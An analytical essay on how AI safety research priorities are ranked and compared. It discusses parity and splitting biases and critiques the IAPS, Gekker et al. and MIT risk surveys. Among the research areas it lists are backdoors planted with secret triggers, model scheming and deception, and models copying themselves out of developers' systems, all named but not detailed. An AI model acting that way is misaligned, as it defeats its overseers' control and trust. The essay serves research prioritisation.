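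OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers had given to agents and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A student who took over an intern's task after reading only the headline might expect to leave the agent alone for days, but would probably have to step in on the first afternoon.

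OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Its success rates therefore don't measure how agents perform when it is unclear what would count as success, which was the main difficulty in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If that happens elsewhere, agenda writers may help their readers more by adding a good test to an existing entry than by splitting it again.

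## Comparability: when two problems can be placed on one scale

A funder may find several problems it could act on and still have to choose between them. The comparison can go wrong before anybody has formed a view about which problem is more important. Two entries can share a scale if they meet five conditions:

1. Neither entry contains the other.
2. The value of solving one does not depend on whether somebody solves the other.
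3. One criterion applies to both.
4. Both stand for a similar amount of work.
5. The person judging them knows both subjects.

The headings of the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues include pairs that break each of these.

### Pairs that cannot share a scale

The survey's challenge on jailbreaks and prompt injections includes the lack of reliable privilege levels. There is little point in asking whether this problem matters more than the whole challenge, because overcoming the challenge would include overcoming this part. A funder could sensibly ask whether the privilege problem matters more than the rest of the challenge.

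Two entries can also overlap without either containing the other. The survey has a subchallenge on overseeing LLM agents and another, under evaluation, on scalable oversight. If the work they share is worth c, and the rest of each is worth a and b, then the two are worth a + c and b + c. A judge can still rank them, because c is the same in both, but a funder who adds the two values counts c twice.

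The survey lists better metrics of safety and a better account of the trade-offs between safety and performance as separate problems. Charting such a trade-off requires a way to measure safety. Suppose the metrics alone are worth 2 points, and the account of trade-offs is worth 1 point without them and 10 with them. A judge who expects somebody else to supply the metrics will rank the trade-offs first, by 10 to 2, while a judge who assumes nothing else changes will rank the metrics first, by 2 to 1. The organisers of a poll can prevent this disagreement by telling judges what to assume, or by offering the two problems as a package worth 12 points.

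Some pairs of problems have no criterion in common. One subchallenge is detecting and removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a secret trigger. Another is determining whether "value alignment" is the right framework. A judge could rate work on backdoors by the share of them it would catch, but that measure does not apply to a question about frameworks.

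In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared a covering consideration. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only in some respect, such as chess, spelling or creativity. If the consideration doesn't apply to one of the things, Chang calls the pair noncomparable. Her example is the number five and a Mozart concerto with respect to beauty of sound.

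A covering consideration can be broad. In comparing careers, it may be just a list that includes salary, interest and time for family. "Importance" could work this way for research problems, and it would apply to both backdoors and frameworks. The judges would need to use the same list, because otherwise one might rate importance to science while another rated importance to public safety.

Differences in the amount of work two problems require are harder to spot, because an agenda may number a large problem and a small one in the same way. The survey has one subchallenge on global economic development and another on whether interpretations of a model depend on the choice of dataset. Suppose resolving the first is worth 100 points and takes 50 team-years, while resolving the second is worth 6 points and takes 2 team-years. The economic problem is worth far more in total, but the dataset problem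 yields 3 points per team-year, compared with 2 for the economic problem.

Even that division assumes that the work produces value at a steady rate. If the economic problem yields nothing until the last few years, a grant for two team-years produces no value. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by asking experts to imagine the same $10 million going to every area, however broad.

Judges may also know too little about one of the problems to compare it with the other. Few people are well placed to compare whether in-context learning is due to mesa-optimisation with the economic challenges that LLMs pose for education. An economist may know nothing about mesa-optimisation, and a machine-learning researcher may feel qualified to rate the education problem based on their own schooling. Broad entries often have familiar names, so judges are likely to have an opinion on them whether or not they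 know the research.

### What rewriting can cure

Containment, dependence and unequal work often come from how entries are written, and better wording can remove them. For example, an editor could replace the entry on global economic development with a study of how LLMs affect wages in one export industry, which would be much closer in size to the dataset problem. More precise versions of the ten hard problems from Leech and colleagues would also be easier to compare.

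But the original problems may rank differently from their sharpened versions. The wage study might be worth less than the dataset study even if global development is worth more than interpretability as a whole. A funder choosing between programmes would need to know how well each study represents its programme.

Other difficulties remain after rewriting. Suppose a funder has two proposals, each costing £500,000 over two years. One tests ways to stop LLMs from discriminating against some groups of job applicants. The other tests ways to stop LLMs from helping people make biological weapons. Both fit under existing subchallenges of the survey, and the same well-informed person judges both by how much harm they would prevent.

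The first project would probably help many people a little, while the second has a small chance of preventing mass deaths. They are hard to compare partly because nobody knows how small that chance is, and more evidence could help with that. But even a judge who knew the exact probability might not know how to weigh a great deal of unfairness against a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Multiplying probabilities by harms gives an answer only if the judge can already measure both harms in the same unit. Splitting, merging or rewording the problem statements would not provide that unit.

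### Chang's small-improvement argument

Most people assume that if two things are comparable, one must be better than the other or they must be equally good. Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and thinks it is false. The first part of the case against it is an argument that Ronald de Sousa introduced and Joseph Raz later used. For items A and B, and an improved version of A called A+:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
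2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The last step follows because anything better than A would also be better than B if A and B were equal.

Chang's main example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. If neither seems better, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. The same can happen with the two proposals for AI research. A few extra test cases would make the project on discrimination slightly better, but a judge who had been unable to put either project first would probably still be unable to.

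Chang uses a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the obvious reply that one career is better and the chooser doesn't know which. The coffee is sharp and pungent, and the tea is soothing and fragrant. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Since the question is only which tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

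That example applies only partly to research, because nobody has as much authority over a research project's value as over their own taste. Chang also describes a university committee that compares the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, argue at length, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, so they are not merely uncertain. A reviewing panel that has studied two proposals this closely is in a similar position, although it must also predict results that don't exist yet.

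Many philosophers conclude from such cases that the items are incomparable. Chang disagrees, and argues for a fourth relation, called parity, with what she calls a chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and neither is more creative than the other. Now imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A small change in one respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable. If that is right, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, and Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par.

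Parity causes trouble for any ranking that gives each entry a single score. If A and A+ are both on a par with B, a ranker might want to give all three the same score, even though A+ is better than A and ought to score higher.

Joshua Gert proposed giving each item a range of values and counting one item as better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Under this rule, a project that scores 3 to 5 is neither better nor worse than one that scores 4 to 7. But suppose a small improvement raises the first project's range to 3.1 to 5.1. The new range overlaps with the old one, so the rule does not count the improved project as better than the original. Chang (2005) rejects Gert's model in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. She argues that only one rule for comparing ranges could make room for parity, and that people might reasonably reject that rule too.

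### An objection from ordinary language

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue in *The case for comparability* that the Trichotomy Thesis is part of the logic of comparative words. The thesis holds that if two things have a place on a scale, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other on it. If somebody says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, listeners conclude that Kyle's is better. This would be a mistake if the two papers could be on a par, since neither would be as good as the other and neither would be better. But the inference seems valid for almost any adjective, including invented ones, and Dorr and colleagues think the Trichotomy Thesis best explains why.

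According to Dorr and colleagues, the proposed AI project on discrimination is also either better than the one on weapons, worse, or exactly as good, even if nobody can tell which. They accept that people often see no principled way to weigh one respect against another, but do not think this shows the comparison has no answer.

A defender of parity could reply that people normally say a paper "isn't as good" when they have already judged it to be worse. Someone who thought two papers were on a par would be unlikely to say this, so the inference may seem safe only because people rarely meet cases where it would fail. Dorr and colleagues partly answer this by showing the same pattern in other phrases. For example, if one paper is "no better" than another, listeners conclude that the other is at least as good.

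Many other philosophers think that hard comparisons are merely vague, as it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that people can settle a vague case by arbitrary decision. Once they agree to call the man bald, no real question remains. But if you declare that investment banking is a better career than interior design, you still don't know which is better. A funder who ranked discrimination above weapons by decree would be in the same position.

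The dispute affects how long a funder should keep looking for an answer. If Dorr and colleagues are right, one project is better and more study might identify it. If the two projects are on a par, neither is better, so more study will not settle the choice. Chang thinks it is then roughly right to say that either choice is rationally permissible. The funder can choose the project it is willing to commit to, but its published ranking should not suggest that the other is worse.

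With this freedom, a funder might drop A+ for B one year and B for A the next. Each switch would look reasonable, yet the funder would end up with A, which is worse than A+. Chang accepts this consequence. She thinks people can rationally change direction in this way in hard cases but not in vague ones.

### Whether judges correct for size

Experiments on judgement suggest that many judges would not adjust enough for uneven entries if a survey's organisers left the adjustment to them.

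The closest experiments come from decision analysis, where people often score an option by adding up its values on several attributes:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1. An analyst often arranges the attributes under broad objectives in a value tree, much as an agenda arranges entries under headings.

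In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people value trees with three objectives, spelled out in three to six attributes depending on the version. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggested that spelling out attributes makes them come to mind more easily and seem more prominent.

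*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a more exact model, in which people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in each part of the tree, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Suppose someone thinks three objectives deserve a third of the weight each. If one objective has two attributes, the others have one each, and all four attributes are in a single list, each attribute starts with a quarter of the weight, so the objective with two starts with half. If the person adjusts 70% of the way back to a third, that objective ends up with about 38%.

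The same model predicts that an item's starting weight depends on its level. A judge of the five problems of 2016 would start by giving distributional shift 20% of the weight. In the 2021 agenda, distributional shift is two levels further down. A judge who divided the weight equally at each level would start by giving 12.5% to the whole area that includes it, and distributional shift would get only part of that. The judge would have to correct for this difference even if their opinion of distributional shift had not changed.

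Later research shows that the effect of splitting is less predictable. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) uses data from earlier experiments to show that averages over large groups do not describe individuals. Averages also tend towards equal weights, so a group can show a pattern that few of its members follow. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight, and could change the order of the attributes. One explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another.

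Splitting an attribute in two could raise or lower its total weight. Suppose people rank three attributes and give them 3, 2 and 1 points in order, so the top one has half the weight. Someone then splits the top attribute in two, and people give the four attributes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If both halves still rank above everything else, they get 7 of the 10 points, and their combined share rises to 70%. But each half may now seem minor. If they fall to the bottom two places, they get only 3 points, and their share drops to 30%.

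These experiments apply most directly when experts divide 100 points or a budget among research problems. If experts instead score each problem separately from 1 to 5, the total is not fixed, so one problem can score higher without lowering the others. Extra detail could still make a problem seem more important. Agenda writers can therefore expect splitting a favourite problem to make some difference, but they cannot assume it will help.

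In decision analysis, the weight of an attribute should depend on how much the options differ on it. If all the flats cost between £900 and £910 a month, price should have almost no weight in the choice, however important money is. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that when the range changed, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. This bias appeared with both methods tested, but was smaller with one that used regression.

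For a research problem, the equivalent of the range is how much of the problem a project would resolve. A project that cuts a model's failures from 10% to 9% covers a tenth of the range of one that cuts them to zero. If expert judges behave like the people in this experiment, they will rate both projects largely by how serious the failures are. An entry that addresses only a small part of an important problem would then score too high.

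### Unpacking and partitions

People also judge how likely events are, and the level of detail affects these judgements too. Tversky and Koehler set out a theory of this in *Support Theory* (1994). People attach a probability to a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. If s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability that A is true and B is not is

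P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If "homicide" has a support of 2 as the explanation for a death and "accident" has 8, the judged probability of homicide is 20%. "Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" covers the same deaths as "homicide", but thinking about the two cases separately might raise the support to 2.5 and the probability to about 24%. Unpacking "accident" into traffic accidents, drowning and so on would lower the judged probability of homicide. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the probabilities of two alternatives added up to 1, as predicted, while those of three or more separate parts tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

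The survey by Anwar and colleagues divides its challenge on interpretability into 11 subchallenges and its challenge on safety-performance trade-offs into four. If experts had to say how likely it is that some weakness in interpretability will contribute to a serious accident, those who had just read all 11 headings would probably give a higher figure than those who had seen only the title. Support theory's results on unpacking concern events that can happen in any one of several ways, and an accident needs only one of the 11 weaknesses. The results apply less well to the chance that researchers will solve interpretability, because a full solution has to deal with all 11.

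Fox and Clemen studied a related effect in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). Analysts often ask people to divide 100% of probability among a complete list of events that cannot occur together. Fox and Clemen found that the answers leaned towards equal shares for whatever events were listed. They suggested that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and adjust it too little.

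The same sentence can suggest different lists of possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest or that it won't, may start from a probability of one half, while someone who thinks of seven, one for each day, may start from one seventh.

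The table shows what a pure ignorance prior would imply for the 2024 survey. A judge with this prior, asked which part of the survey will produce the most useful result of the next five years, would give every line on the page the same chance.

| What the judge sees | Scientific understanding | Development and deployment | Sociotechnical challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 categories | 33% | 33% | 33% |
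| 18 challenges | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 213 research questions | 31% | 30% | 39% |

The sociotechnical category ranks last when the judge sees challenges and first when the judge sees questions. Any real expert would adjust from these starting points, but if experts adjust too little, their answers will keep some of the difference between the rows.

People treat money in a similar way. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread enjoyable experiences over future periods and chose from a menu. Of all these experiments, the one on beneficiaries most resembles a funder dividing a budget. The effect of grouping was weaker among people with more relevant experience of telling the options apart and among those with stronger preferences.

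This gives some reason to trust specialists more than the general public, but specialists rating a long agenda have experience with only a few of its entries. They may rate their own subject with little bias and rely on the list's layout for the rest. Organisers could measure this by splitting one heading into three for half of their experts, then comparing the two groups' totals for that heading.

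### How medicine and conservation fix the size

Other fields that rank research priorities have rules about the size of an entry. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method for setting priorities in global child health distinguishes three sizes. A research avenue is a broad line of inquiry, a research option is roughly a programme of several years, and a research question is about as specific as the title of a single paper. By these definitions, reward hacking would be an avenue, and most entries in the 2024 survey would fall somewhere between an option and a question.

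Experts then score each item separately on criteria such as whether research could answer it, whether the resulting treatment would reach the people who need it, and how much disease it could prevent. They answer yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5). They can also leave an answer blank if they don't know enough, which addresses the condition that a judge should know both subjects.

In a CHNRI exercise on childhood pneumonia, published in 2011, 45 researchers suggested more than 500 ideas, which the organisers merged into 158 questions. Merging removes overlaps but gives the organisers a good deal of influence. If they combine a popular idea with two weak ones, experts may approve the combination because of the popular idea. The three sizes also describe an entry's form better than the work it requires, since one paper may need a survey of 50 families and another a trial in several countries.

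In conservation science, William Sutherland and colleagues run exercises that reduce a large number of suggestions to 100 questions. Each question must be one that a realistic research design could answer, with a scope that a research team could manage, and general topics do not qualify. The answer should be factual and not depend on value judgements. The question of who owns the data an LLM creates would probably fail, because the answer depends partly on what the law ought to protect.

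In their 2006 exercise on British ecology, Sutherland and colleagues consulted at least 654 policymakers and academics and began with 1,003 questions. Representatives of policy organisations chose the final 100 at a two-day workshop. Despite the rule about scope, they preferred general questions to narrow ones, and the organisers called this preference the most striking result. The organisers explained that policy deals with broad issues, while scientists are usually better equipped to answer specific questions, so researchers may first have to extract a specific question from the general one.

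The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on ten research priorities for a condition. The participants submit uncertainties in their own words. The organisers then group these into summary questions, check that existing research has not already answered them, and put the list to a wider vote before a final workshop.

A partnership on Parkinson's disease, which reported in 2014, received 4,100 responses from 1,000 people. These contained 94 distinct unanswered questions. A vote by 475 people reduced the list to 26, and 27 people then met and agreed on the top ten. The participants' overall aspiration was a cure, but the organisers reported it separately from the ten priorities. If it had been an eleventh entry, it would have contained or outweighed most of the others.

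The ten priorities still differ in breadth. Balance and falls, stress and anxiety, and dementia could each occupy many research teams, and a researcher has to choose a treatment, a group of patients and a measure of success before starting a study on any of them. Another priority, better ways of monitoring the disease, would make trials on several of the others easier to run, but it is ranked as though its value were independent of theirs.

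## Two expert rankings and what they found

Unlike the rankings in medicine and conservation, two recent rankings of research on AI safety and security had no rules about the size of an entry. O'Brien and colleagues published one in May 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI security company Irregular or the research organisation RAND, published the other in 2026. A larger 2026 survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ranks the risks of AI instead of research on them.

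### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors whose papers they had chosen as examples of each sub-area. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each participant picked familiar categories from a list of 20, then rated the sub-areas within them. They made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per person and five for each of the 105 sub-areas.

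The experts gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** resolving the sub-area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

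O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the five sub-areas with the highest scores:

| Sub-area | Promise | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new abilities and scaling patterns for particular tasks | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
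| Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Monitoring and overseeing LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The top entry was about forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they get larger. Theoretical research on machine learning ranked near the bottom, including work on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as it grows. The people who gave these low ratings had chosen the category themselves, so they probably knew the subject.

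The promise score is a rough guide to what a grant would achieve, because the importance statement is about resolving a sub-area completely, while the tractability statement is only about making significant progress. An area would still score 5 out of 25 if every expert strongly agreed that it was important and strongly disagreed that the money would help. The ratings also measure how strongly experts agree that an effect would be significant, rather than how large it would be, so an expert who was certain of a modest effect could give a high rating.

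### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues also list the sub-areas whose importance was furthest above their tractability. Their summary mentions eight of these, but their table has nine. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who can use a model and how, has the largest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Five others are also about security:

- keeping the supply chain for AI software secure
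- preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems
- protecting model weights and the keys that unlock them
- confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and code while a computer is processing them
- detecting tampered models or poisoned training data.

The remaining three are the mechanisms of LLM reasoning, ways of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and a training method called iterated distillation and amplification.

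The summary calls such areas "not tractable" with $10 million over two years, which is stronger than the ratings justify. Only two of the nine have an average tractability rating below 3, the neutral point. The other seven average between 3.00 and 3.50, so the experts who rated them were undecided or divided.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for some of the security areas. That may be right, but they did not ask the experts what a larger sum would achieve. A low rating could mean that the work needs $100 million or ten years, or that nobody has a good idea of how to do it.

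### What three or four ratings can support

Three people rated the top entry's importance, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped to 19.13, tying it with cyber evaluations for fourth place. Lower positions are no more secure, because the scores from sixth to tenth place span only 18.59 to 18.00.

Some sub-areas received more ratings. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden abilities in models, which ranked sixth, and at least 14 rated evaluation methods, which ranked 14th. These results are better evidence that the respondents valued those subjects, but not that their exact ranks are right.

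O'Brien and colleagues left 29 sub-areas, more than a quarter of the list, out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. The survey doesn't show whether these areas are unpromising or just have few specialists among the respondents. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list.

The same people also didn't rate every entry, so an area can rank highly because its specialists are generous or believe in their own work. O'Brien and colleagues began recruiting with researchers who had published on the sub-areas, which makes this more likely. They list respondents' bias towards their own research among the problems for future surveys to address.

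For similar reasons, one of their most optimistic findings is weaker than it looks. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one research area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. But they were mostly rating subjects they had chosen to work on, so it would be surprising if many had found nothing worth funding.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and that four of the five areas with the strongest agreement are among the 15 most promising. This is partly because an average close to 5 on a scale that ends at 5 leaves little room for disagreement.

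Two entries on the list of the 15 most promising areas do not meet its requirement of an average of at least 4 for both importance and tractability. Safety in multi-agent interactions, in 11th place, has a tractability of 3.86. The mechanisms of LLM reasoning, in 12th, have 3.50 and also appear on the list of areas that are hard to advance. Evaluation methods are 14th on the list, but elsewhere in the document O'Brien and colleagues describe them as 12th, which would be their position without these two entries.

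### How many evaluations are in the top ten?

Six of the top ten sub-areas are evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings. Three of the six are in the table above. The other three are detecting hidden abilities, evaluating groups of interacting agents, and "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities".

Two of the six evaluations are about cyberattacks. If they had been a single entry with a similar score, the 11th-placed area would have moved up and the top ten would have included five evaluations. The CBRN entry covers four kinds of weapon. Splitting it into four entries with the same scores would have raised the number of evaluations in the top ten to eight, again without any change in the experts' opinions.

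The average scores are less sensitive to this than the count is. Every sub-area on evaluations for specific dangers ranked in the top 30, as did every one on interactions between agents. A funder can reasonably conclude that the respondents thought well of evaluations, but can't tell from "six of the top ten" how much of a budget to spend on evaluations.

The survey's entries also differ greatly in breadth. One entry, iterated distillation and amplification, is a single proposed method for training a system on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. An AI system helps break a difficult task into easier ones, researchers train a more capable system on the results, and they repeat the process with the new system. Another entry, "Evaluation methodology and metrics", covers the design of better measures for any model, how the software around a model affects its results, and the trade-offs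 between safety and performance. Anwar and colleagues listed those trade-offs as a separate challenge.

Experts gave the two entries similar ratings for importance (4.00 for the training method and 4.14 for evaluation) but very different ones for tractability (3.22 and 4.20). To agree that $10 million would bring progress, a respondent has to believe in the specific training method but, for evaluation, only that at least one of many possible projects would succeed. This difference in breadth could explain some of the tractability gap, although evaluation may also be the better investment.

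### How Gekker and colleagues chose their priorities

Gekker and colleagues first interviewed five experts, which produced a list of 60 possible projects in AI security. Fourteen people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then met at a workshop. They proposed more projects, and 68 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. The participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

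Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating the people involved. Two researchers used public sources to count existing attempts at each project, excluding small ones such as student projects. Gekker and colleagues combined importance, effort and existing work into a measure of cost-effectiveness. They acknowledge that they may have missed confidential work in industry and government. Broadly worded projects may also match more existing attempts than narrow ones, which would lower the broad projects' scores.

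The published agenda lists ten priorities for importance and ten for cost-effectiveness, but the appendix that explains the selection contradicts itself. Its text places two projects in both top tens: protocols for auditing AI companies and a risk management framework for AI agents. However, the framework ranked 11th for importance in the scores, so only the auditing protocols were in both. The text also describes merging three projects on sharing information, including one on incident reporting, while a note under a table names incident response instead. The score tables include incident reporting in the merged entry and list incident response separately. The tables are also consistent with the agenda's total of 18 priorities, while the text's account is not.

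The table below follows the scores, before any merging.

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI deterrence strategy (46.89) | Hub for AI security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing intelligence on threats with AI companies (46.75) | Auditing protocols (1.74) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Recommendations for incident response (1.00) |
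| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security (38.50) | Threat models of AI as an attacker (0.65) |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information (37.89) | Recommendations for incident reporting (0.59) |
| 8 | Auditing protocols (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Analysis of how cyber capabilities affect society (0.53) |
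| 10 | Provable prevention of dangerous actions (35.20) | Standard terminology (0.51) |

National programmes lead the importance list, and a public collection of guidance and training materials leads the cost-effectiveness list. Nearly everything else on the cost-effectiveness list is also something people can write, such as a standard, a protocol or a set of recommendations. The importance list includes new hardware, unsolved research problems and decisions that only a government can make. The two lists therefore separate projects by size as well as by how good an investment they are.

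This affects how a funder should use them. The hub is the most cost-effective project, but it only needs to be built once, and its importance score is less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's. A foundation with a small budget might start there. A government would soon run out of useful ways to spend money on the hub and would have to choose among the larger projects.

### How one top mark put the hub first

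Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a steeper scale, on which 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10 and 5 became 100. They based the new values on the wording of the guide participants used. On this scale, one rating of 5 counts as much as ten ratings of 4.

For some projects, the converted average and its standard deviation (a measure of how much the ratings vary) fit only one set of ratings. The table shows three of these projects, with the number of participants who gave each rating.

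| Project | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ordinary average | Converted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Permission frameworks | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 46.00 |
| Resource hub | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 |

Only nine of the 14 participants rated the deterrence strategy. It ranks above permission frameworks because a larger share of its raters gave it a 5. Permission frameworks have a higher average rating, from 12 participants, none of whom rated them below 3.

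The hub ranked first because one participant gave it a 5, which supplied 100 of its 105 converted points. If that participant had given it a 4, its importance score would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75. Its cost-effectiveness would have fallen in proportion, from 2.29 to about 0.33, too low to make the list.

Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. It is still defensible, because a national programme to protect AI systems might well be ten times as important as a useful improvement to them, and a scale from 1 to 5 cannot express that. But a steep scale needs more raters, since each top rating has so much influence.

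### Commercial interests and the review

Gekker and colleagues disclose which recommendations could bring work to their own companies. Irregular sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents, the subject of several priorities.

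The independent reviewers read the full disclosure before they began and had to judge the method as well as the recommendations, which is a stronger check than disclosure alone. Reviewers would still find it difficult to tell whether a company's business shaped which projects were on the list, or whether its founders went into business because they already thought those projects mattered.

The published cost-effectiveness list leaves out the auditing protocols, one of Irregular's own services, because they were already on the importance list. Someone who reads only the summary will not learn that they came second for cost-effectiveness, and this omission counts against a simple explanation based on self-interest.

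### Where the two rankings agree

Three projects from the workshop closely match sub-areas in the IAPS survey, and both groups of experts rated them high for importance but low for what a given effort would achieve. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance at the workshop but had a cost-effectiveness of only 0.02. In the IAPS survey, it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The other two projects, protecting model weights and preventing models from copying themselves out of a developer's systems, follow the same pattern.

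This agreement is more informative than the top entry in either ranking, because the two groups used different scales and the matching entries are roughly similar in size. The rankings are not completely independent, however. For example, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised on the IAPS survey and co-wrote the security agenda. A low cost-effectiveness score at the workshop can also mean that many groups are already working on a project, whereas the IAPS respondents rated only what more money would do.

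### Ranking risks instead of research

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. Experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

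They rated 24 kinds of risk, called subdomains, which belong to seven broader domains. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the main scenario, governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. The five most severe subdomains were:

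| Subdomain | Domain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious actors and misuse | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
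| False information | Misinformation | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The averages differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within the top five means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap.

The order of the seven domains depends on how a reader combines their subdomains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm has the most subdomains in the top five (two of its six), but misinformation has the highest proportion (one of its two). MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool for exploring the results, can also show the average for each domain.

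An average can hide a severe risk among milder ones. The AI system safety domain includes dangerous capabilities, but also the welfare of AI systems, which received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading those ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant, because their scale of harms covered only people and institutions, and many experts did not know how to apply it. Including AI welfare in the average would lower the domain's score for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI systems are.

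The names of the levels can also be confusing. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, Burnham writes that 18 of 24 "domains" had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These 24 are the subdomains, which Saeri and colleagues sometimes also call domains.

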